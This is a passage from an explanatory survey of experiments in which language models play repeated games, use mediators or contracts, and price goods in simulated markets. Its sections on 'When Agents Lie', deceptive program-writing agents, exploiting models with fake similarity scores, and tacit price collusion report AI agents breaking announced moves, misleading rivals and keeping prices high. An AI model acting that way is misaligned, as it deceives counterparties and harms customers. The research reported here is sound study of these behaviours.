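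The programs sustained profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", and the market price became less informative about the asset's value. One of the two separate mechanisms the paper finds is a price trigger, in which traders punish deviation by trading aggressively after suspicious price movements, much as sellers start price wars in Green and Porter's model.

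The other mechanism, which needs no punishment, is what Fair Observer calls "homogenized learning biases", meaning that the programs make the same kind of error. For example, large orders might earn $100 on average but vary widely, while small orders reliably earn $80. If bad luck lowers a program's estimate for large orders to $60, it stops placing them and may never find out that the estimate is wrong. If good luck raises the estimate to $140, the program keeps placing large orders and the estimate falls again. Programs that share this bias all tend towards small orders, and their profits rise together.

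Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper's abstract rules out. For the price trigger, the dispute is mostly about the word "collusion", since the traders are deterring each other at the expense of the rest of the market. The objection is stronger for the shared bias, because no trader is responding to what another might do. The two cases would probably also need different remedies. A program that explored more, or learned from the orders it didn't place, might lose the bias and start competing, but better learning could make a price trigger work more reliably.

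## Language models in the prisoner's dilemma and other small games

A Q-learning program may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, but a language model can follow a recognisable one from the first round because its training text includes a lot about games and how people treat each other. This makes experiments on language models quick to run but harder to interpret, since a new sentence in the prompt can change the result as much as new payoffs can.

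### How a trial runs

The experimenter's program sends the model a prompt that describes the game, extracts the move from the reply and calculates both players' points. It then adds the round to the history and sends the longer prompt to get the next move. The model doesn't change between rounds, so the history in the prompt is its only information about its opponent.

Affonso's prompts give the rules, including the payoffs and the number of rounds, then the history of play, and end with a request for a move. Affonso labels the options with letters such as J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect". The pair of letters changes between trials and the order of the options changes between rounds, so a preference for J or for the first option won't look like cooperation. Many experimenters also state a goal, usually to score as many points as possible.

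Most models generate text partly at random, so a single game is weak evidence of how a model usually plays. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, estimated that single-round games need about 150 runs before the share of detectable differences between models levels off. Affonso ran 51,906 trials across 38 games, but the nine largest models played each fixed opponent only once per game.

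### From 1.5% to 71.5%

Cooperation varied enormously between Affonso's 25 models. The table shows the most and least cooperative models and two in between.

| | All rounds | First round | Last round | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
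| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7% | 89.7% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These figures pool ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and most of the others are group dilemmas, such as paying into a shared fund. The largest models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, while smaller ones such as GPT-5 Nano also played against themselves and each other. A model that reciprocates will have a low overall cooperation rate if many of its opponents defect. The first round avoids this problem because the opponent hasn't moved yet. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is even wider in that round.

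Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6% of the time in round nine, and its behavior did not change in round ten, the last round. It seems to have kept responding to its opponent as before. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost completely stopped cooperating in the last round. Other Claude models were less consistent than Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% in round nine to 32.2% in round ten.

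Affonso describes the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders" that resemble grim trigger, because the Gemini models almost never cooperated right after a defection. This doesn't distinguish the two strategies, since tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either. They differ in what they do once the opponent has gone back to cooperating, which the table's last two columns don't show.

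Affonso also reports that cooperation fell 33-fold across OpenAI's model generations, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. That comparison covers only small models, and the Nano models are smaller than the Mini ones, but the rate still fell to 6.3% among the Mini models alone. OpenAI's larger models show no such trend, with GPT-4.1 cooperating 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Google's rates rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%). A company that updates its agent to a newer model can't assume that the agent will treat others as it did before.

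### Comparing the models' strategies with the theory

A cooperation rate doesn't reveal a player's strategy. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, with the standard payoffs and the moves labelled L and R. The answers give a complete strategy for a player that remembers one round, and theory can be used to predict how that strategy would fare against any opponent.

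When the game's length was given only as "several rounds", all five models cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four always cooperated in the first round. They responded differently to defection. GPT-4o played grim trigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro played roughly win-stay-lose-shift, and Llama 3.3 70B played a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. Claude Sonnet 4 played a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only if it cooperated in the previous round and the other player defected. GPT-5's strategy was somewhere between Forgiver and win-stay-lose-shift.

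Forgiver punishes too mildly, for the same reason as win-stay-lose-shift. A player who always defects against it gets 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so always defecting is slightly better than cooperating at any δ below 1. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were Nash equilibria in an endless game without discounting, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's still were at a δ of 0.99.

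The prompt then stated the chance that the game would end after each round, which set δ at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. At 0.5, cooperation is still an equilibrium but no longer risk dominant, so a player who is unsure of its opponent has good reason to defect. Claude used Forgiver at every value of δ, and Llama used grim trigger at every value. As δ fell, Gemini became less willing to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less forgiving. Both changes are in the direction that theory predicts. Oddly, Llama had switched from its forgiving strategy to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of ending, even 1%.

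In another set of prompts, each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 10 + x for defecting alone and x for mutual defection. The threshold for grim trigger is then δ ≥ x/10, so cooperation gets harder to sustain as x rises. Most of the models changed strategy as x rose. GPT-5 came close to always defecting at high values of x, and Gemini and GPT-4o moved from win-stay-lose-shift to grim trigger or something like it. But Claude kept using Forgiver up to x = 9. At that value, Claude would average 4.5 points a round against an opponent that always defected, and the opponent would average 14. Claude could get 9 by always defecting too.

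Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and the other four never defected. None of the five reasoned back from the end to defect earlier. Cooperating in the earlier rounds may still be rational, given what Kreps and colleagues proved about reputation. It is harder to explain why four models passed up the extra 2 points for defecting in the last round, if their goal was to score points.

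However, the models may not have been playing to maximise their points. The basic prompt defines the final reward as the total number of points but doesn't include an instruction to maximise it. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost every time. In a long game, two players who always defect each get 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating, so this response would defeat the purpose of the instruction. GPT-5 and Llama kept using strategies that reward cooperation.

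### The same game in other words and other units

One-sentence instructions had large effects in other directions too. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost every time, and "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate whatever the other player did.

Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change (T − R) / (T − P), because the factor cancels out, and every other threshold and equilibrium also stays the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to the structure of the game or to the size of the numbers. Five models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves, for a total of 10,000 games. The prompts used the prison story with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by ten factors ranging from 0.01 to 1,000.

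| | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were fractions and mostly cooperated when they were larger. As the penalties grew, other models cooperated less, or cooperated less at first and then more again, so an average over the five models would hide most of the effect. People's choices also depend on the size of the stakes, but usually only modestly. The models had nothing at stake whatever the size of the penalties, and Han and colleagues don't know whether they were reacting to the size of the numbers or to how decimals are written.

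Each prompt also contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. Part of the result might be explained if the models took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, which is defecting against the other suspect. That doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini would read the word differently when the penalties got larger. A developer who writes "be cooperative" into an agent's instructions needs to check what the agent then does.

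A realistic story can matter even more than a sentence. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 one-shot games. In one, a defence minister and a rival state each choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. The story describes the four outcomes in words, ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

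Several models that also appear in other studies behaved very differently here. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 49% of the prisoner's dilemmas, although it had hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games, where the prospect of later rounds gave it more reason to cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 84%. Affonso had measured 19.9% for the same model and found that it cooperated slightly more after a defection than after cooperation, while in Pal and colleagues' experiment it always opened with cooperation. The settings, opponents and games differed, so all of these figures could be right, but Llama can't be described as either a cooperative or an uncooperative model.

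Gemini 3 Pro behaved as one would expect of a player that cooperates only for the sake of later rounds. It cooperated in only 9% of Cobben and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas, which are told as stories. In Affonso's ten-round games, it usually opened with cooperation, and it defected in the last round. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the one-shot stories, so it did not need the prospect of later rounds to cooperate. Many of the stories also include moral reasons for restraint that have nothing to do with the other player, and Claude may have been responding to those.

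### Tournaments and the problem of famous games

The prisoner's dilemma, its standard payoffs and tit-for-tat appear in many textbooks, so a model that plays well could be reproducing its training data. Giving the moves neutral labels does little to hide the game, because the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 still identify it.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments intended to make memorised answers less useful. Language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of five phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them. The chance that a match would end after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ, the chance of another round, was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at the first two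 values of δ but not at the third.

The language models nearly always survived the tournaments. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did badly in hostile environments. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated them and all but one of its other rivals. Claude 3 Haiku, which took part only in the last tournament, was the quickest to restore cooperation after a defection. These were all small models that are now long out of date, and most of the tournaments ran only once, so the differences in style may not apply to the companies' current models.

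Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected almost 32,000 written explanations of moves. The models often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using, and the researchers conclude that this reasoning drove their decisions. One example gives some reason to doubt this. Gemini was playing against generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a tenth of defections. After three rounds, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice, decided that it would probably defect again, and defected. Gemini was right to consider its opponent's strategy but misjudged it. Generous tit-for-tat defects only in reply to a defection, so Gemini had provoked both defections. If Gemini had also defected in the third round, cooperating from then on would have earned it about 9.3 further points on average, compared with about 5.6 for defecting from then on.

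Models could also have learned from textbooks that short games favour defection, so varying the ending doesn't rule out memory. A better test is to use a less familiar problem. Pal and colleagues asked for strategies that depended on the last two rounds, which have been written about far less. When the game was almost certain to continue, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that were cooperative and in equilibrium, but Gemini and Llama didn't.

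*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that language models also did well in a much larger tournament, performing about as well as the best of the 240 classical strategies they faced. They adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy in the middle of a game. As in Axelrod's tournaments, success depends on who else is playing. When Pal and colleagues ran tournaments among their five models' strategies, Claude's won 12 out of 15. A constant defector could take advantage of Claude's strategy, but the tournaments seldom included one.

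### Chicken and coordination games

In Affonso's data, models differed less in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. Twenty of the 25 models went straight in fewer than 9% of rounds. Swerving so often avoids crashes, but an opponent that knew it was facing one of these models could go straight every time at little risk.

Mammadli and colleagues found exceptions among ten models whose weights anyone can download. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 went straight in 96% of its games, while the other two versions, with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, never did. The 3-billion version had the best average score of all ten models, and the 8-billion version had the worst because enough of its opponents also went straight. Tests of one size of Granite can therefore be a poor guide to how another will play.

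In Cobben and colleagues' stories, models made the choice that was best for the two players together in 77% of chicken games, against 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which in chicken often counts one side yielding as equal to both yielding. The average was 57% in stag hunts, where cooperation should in theory be easier than in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash fits this well, cooperating in 85% of stag hunts and 18% of dilemmas. But GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 31% of stag hunts and 59% of dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.5 also cooperated less often in the stag hunt. The risk that the other player would defect may have affected these two models' choices more than the temptation to defect did. The two games also used different stories, which could also explain the result.

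The models did better at pure coordination, where both players want the same thing and only have to pick the same option, averaging 80%. They averaged 47% in the "battle of the sexes", in which the players want to match but each prefers a different option. That is close to the 50% maximum for two players who choose independently and each pick their own favourite with the same probability. The two Claude models reached 66% and 68%, so something in the stories must have helped their copies settle on the same option.

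Older models had more trouble with such games. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma and, once the other player had defected, never cooperated again, a strategy known as grim trigger. GPT-4 did worse at coordination, but improved when it was first prompted to predict the other player's move. Its permanent defection has become a standard example of how language models play, but newer models' responses to defection range from grim trigger to Forgiver.

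### Announcing one move and making another

Real agents can usually talk before they act, which in theory should help in coordination games but achieve little in a dilemma.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of five agents that played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then chose its actual move after reading all the announcements. Agents were free to make a different move from the one they had announced. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

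Each model's honesty depended heavily on the game. Claude did what it announced all 1,000 times in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, a relative of the stag hunt. It broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where one player has to accept a loss to save the rest. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the first game and 96.7% in the "diner's dilemma", a group version of the prisoner's dilemma in which five people split a restaurant bill and each gains by ordering an expensive meal.

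Where models most often acted differently from what they had announced, their private plans had already described the difference more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model made its choice. The planning prompt also has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will announce, which may itself suggest that the two could differ.

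Broken announcements didn't always hurt anyone. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of theirs by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, almost the maximum for a group that cooperates, while the GPT-5.2 agents all ordered expensive meals and got 2. Communication doesn't guarantee a good result among copies of the same model either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Claude agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

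In mixed groups, Llama scored well below the other models. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points when grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 points when grouped with four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. It was much smaller in the other games, where players don't gain points directly when others believe their announcements.

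Claude and GPT-5.2 both ordered the expensive meal in every round, so neither exploited the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had been the most cooperative model in Affonso's games, but the two results don't contradict each other, because Shi and colleagues told it to "maximize your outcome" and used a larger group. In the first round, about 90% of the agents' announcements were false promises to order the cheap meal. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their ratings of their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, though their payoffs had stayed at 2 points a round.

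## Experiments comparing repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

People who run a marketplace or a shared server usually can't write the instructions for the agents that use it, but they can change the rules under which those agents interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such changes using language models. The models either played the same partner repeatedly, saw each new partner's record, could let a mediator move for them, or could sign a contract.

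### The four arrangements in the prisoner's dilemma

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Under repetition, another round follows with probability δ = 0.8. This is above the grim trigger threshold of (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. The models see only the last three rounds, but three rounds of punishment are enough to deter defection. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each of the next three rounds, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 points.

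In the reputation condition, players change partners every round, so only someone other than the victim can punish a defector. In the simpler version, players see what happened in their new partner's last three rounds. In the fuller version, they also see what that partner's earlier opponents had done before, and so on. This extra history can show whether a player who defected was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a known defector. If nobody can tell the difference, punishing a defector damages the punisher's own record.

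A mediator moves on behalf of the players who delegate to it, by a rule announced in advance. A good rule here is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives Row less than defecting, and it gives more if Column delegates too. A mediator that also cooperated for a lone delegator would be useless, because Column could defect and get 3.

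A contract moves points between the players depending on what they do. Suppose that anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Column does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation dominant. If both cooperate, neither pays. The contract takes effect only if both players sign it, and somebody must enforce the payment.

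The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one and then voted for any number of proposals. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random, and each model then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can support cooperation. In any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, players with a mediator or a contract can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition, or with reputation based on full histories, if δ is high enough.

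The proofs adapt grim trigger. With mediators, for example, every player proposes the good rule, votes only for it and delegates if it wins. If any other mediator wins, everyone plays the old equilibrium. With reputation, a player loses its good standing only by defecting against partners in good standing, and players defect against anyone who has lost it. Working out who is in good standing can require the whole history, but the experiments cut histories off after a few rounds. For that case and for the simpler version of reputation, Tewolde and colleagues proved only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, so the threats may not be credible.

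Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. If Column always defects and never signs anything, Row gains nothing by cooperating, delegating to a mediator or signing a contract. The theorem therefore doesn't predict what language models will do.

### Scores in a mixed population

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every combination of models played each game three times under each arrangement, except in the reputation games, where partners rotated. The prompts used neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points.

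The experiments also used three other dilemmas. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets that price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly until both reach $2. In the public goods game, three players can pay into a fund that grows by half and is then split equally, so a player gets back only half a point for each point they contribute.

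The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after higher-scoring models had displaced the others.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
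| **Reputation, fuller history** | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, simpler history** | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediators** | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the best average, but the ranking depends on the game. Repetition was nearly as good as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and did best in the trust game. It fell behind in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. In the public goods game, players also can't punish a defector without hurting the third player. The gap between repetition and mediators is uncertain because there were only three runs per combination and results differed greatly between games.

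Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some arrangements may be easier for models to understand than others. A contract states the new incentives outright, and a mediator leaves them only to decide whether to delegate. Voting also helped, because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best action but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

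The averages also don't show how unevenly contracts divided the gains. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

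### Why the same kinds of model defect here and cooperate elsewhere

Without repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts, every model in CoopEval except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected too, although *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning made models less cooperative in public goods games. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to the meta-analyses that Affonso cites.

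This seems to contradict the high cooperation rates that Affonso found for some models, as did Pal and colleagues. The main difference is that their games were repeated. CoopEval's models also cooperated most of the time when they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

Repetition doesn't explain all of the cooperation, because Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of Affonso's final rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in nearly all of Cobben and colleagues' one-shot stories. CoopEval tested neither model. Its instruction to maximise points probably also contributes to the difference in results, since Affonso's sample prompt gives the rules, payoffs and history but no such goal.

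Pal and colleagues found that telling Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to maximise points made them defect almost every time, even in a repeated game. This is harder to reconcile with CoopEval's results. The results may differ because CoopEval's prompt also says that the other player will see the move and that it "may influence their decisions". The difference is probably not due to Pal and colleagues asking for a single letter with no explanation, because Gemini scored equally well in CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma with and without reasoning.

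### When better-scoring models spread

Users may switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which strategies that score above average become more common. All six players start with equal shares of the population. At each step, the simulation updates every share by the rule

new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × average score)

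and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If there were only two models, scoring 2 and 1, the better one's share would rise from 50% to 52.5% after one step and, if the scores stayed the same, to 73% after ten. But the scores do change, because each model now meets a different mix of opponents. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-best score and ended with the second-worst.

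After 1,000 steps without any arrangement, the simulation had eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other, and the average rose to between 0.99 and 1.00. (Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because a model's score there doesn't come from fixed pairings.)

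These near-perfect scores are measured after the models that handled an arrangement badly have disappeared, but a real platform may have to serve those models for years. The simulation also changes only the shares of six existing players, so it can't show whether a new model trained to exploit the others could take over. It runs separately for each game and arrangement, whereas a real user may choose one model for many kinds of interaction.

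### Why reputation did poorly

Under the reputation mechanism, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. A few defectors can therefore give everyone a bad record, because each player who punishes them then looks like a defector to the next partner.

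The fuller histories show why a player defected, so they should have prevented this, but the models scored even lower with them. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the models' written reasoning under reputation, far more than under the other arrangements. Tewolde points out that the experiment gave the models no way to agree on a norm for judging a record. A platform that labelled each agent as in good or bad standing might get better results.

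Reputation worked very well in a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Players averaged 4.96 points with the simpler histories, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no arrangement. They would have averaged 5 if everyone had hunted stag. In a stag hunt, players need records only to reassure each other. The models seem to have used records well for that but badly for deciding whom to punish.

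### Changing the chance of another round

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, changing δ had little effect on the models' average score, which was 1.86 points at a δ of 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. Showing the models the last two or four rounds instead of the last three also made little difference.

All three values of δ are above both the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2 and the risk-dominance threshold of 2/3, so cooperation makes sense at each. But to justify cooperating, a player needs to be at least 43% confident that its partner will play grim trigger if δ is 0.7, and only 11% confident if δ is 0.9. Human subjects cooperate more as the required confidence falls. Either the models were already confident that their partners would play grim trigger, or δ had little effect on their choices, as with Claude and Llama in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Testing values of δ below 1/2 would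 help distinguish these explanations.

Under reputation with the simpler histories, the average fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the opposite of what theory predicts.

### Telling models that their partner is similar

According to one view in decision theory, two players who are likely to make the same choice should cooperate even in a single round. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by giving nine models a similarity score from 0 to 100% before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as CoopEval's.

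Six models always defected at a score of 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and first reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80%. The score above which cooperating is better depends on how a model interprets it. If the score is the chance that both players make the same move, cooperating is better above 75% with these payoffs. Many models instead assumed that a partner who didn't copy them would defect. Under that assumption, defecting is always worth 1 point and cooperating is worth 2 points multiplied by the score, so cooperating is better above 50%.

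GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, usually because it reasoned, as Lewis did, that its choice couldn't affect its partner's. GPT-4o randomised at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at higher scores. This drop disappeared when the prompt specified which test the score came from.

The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the prompt said the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An agent could therefore exploit some models by presenting a fake similarity score and then defecting.

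Models also overrated their similarity to another model when they judged it themselves from that model's answers and reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models' answers often differed, and models given the true agreement rate almost always defected. Models that used their own, much higher ratings recovered 62% of the possible gain from cooperation.

Scores based on actual agreement about moral questions or personality tests recovered about 72%. Kundu and colleagues rank this result just above mediators, but they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's average over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediators and contracts all exceeded 72%, though some of the models were different.

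### Models that write programs for each other to read

Program equilibrium theory assumes that players can understand each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

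Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play ten-round dilemmas. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing, and the agents could rewrite their programs after every game. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not score much more than their opponents.

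The programs read their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of moves. Programs can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading each other's code, so the experiment is a weak test of program equilibrium, and a single round would be a better one.

In replicator dynamics, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that simply maximised payoff took over in a more complex game, where players move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense.

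Agents could also publish their strategies in ordinary language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine such strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide what each would do after reading its opponent's. One player could split a sum equally or keep it all, and every strategy played both roles. The top scorer shared only with strategies that would share with it. Strategies that always shared or always kept everything came last. Conditional sharing required little sacrifice, because receiving a share was worth about five times as much as a player lost by giving one. When the top strategy met a copy of itself, Claude chose to share, without the kind of proof that FairBot needs.

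### The same arrangements for a cartel

CoopEval's theorem is only about the players' payoffs, so it also applies to the two shops that can charge $16 or $14. Suppose they sign an enforceable contract under which a shop that charges $14 pays its rival $2,500. If the rival charges $16, a shop gets $3,000 by charging $16 and $1,500 by charging $14. If the rival charges $14, the shop gets $2,500 by charging $16 and $2,000 by charging $14. Both shops therefore charge $16, and their customers pay the higher price.

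A mediator could do the same if the shops handed their pricing to a service that charges $16 when both use it and $14 when only one does. On CoopEval's scale, this cartel would get the maximum score of 1. Tewolde and colleagues warn about such collusion, and Tewolde reports ongoing work on whether an arrangement can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude against others.

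## Language models as competing sellers in simulated markets

Two shops could form a cartel by signing a contract or sharing a pricing service. In simulated markets, language models have kept prices above the competitive level without doing either, and often without exchanging messages. It is less clear whether they do so by deterring each other from cutting prices.

### Two sellers run by GPT-4

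Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 control of both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning programs. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the number of units the first one sells is

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The last 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller. At the one-shot Nash equilibrium price of 1.47, each seller earns 22.3 a round. At the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns 33.8. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns about 41 and the second about 20.

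The agents aren't given this formula. Each sees its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and a record of the last 100 rounds showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. GPT-4 has no memory between rounds, so each round it writes a plan and a list of insights to read in the next. The prompt tells it to maximise long-run profit and doesn't mention retaliation, cooperation or what kind of rival it faces.

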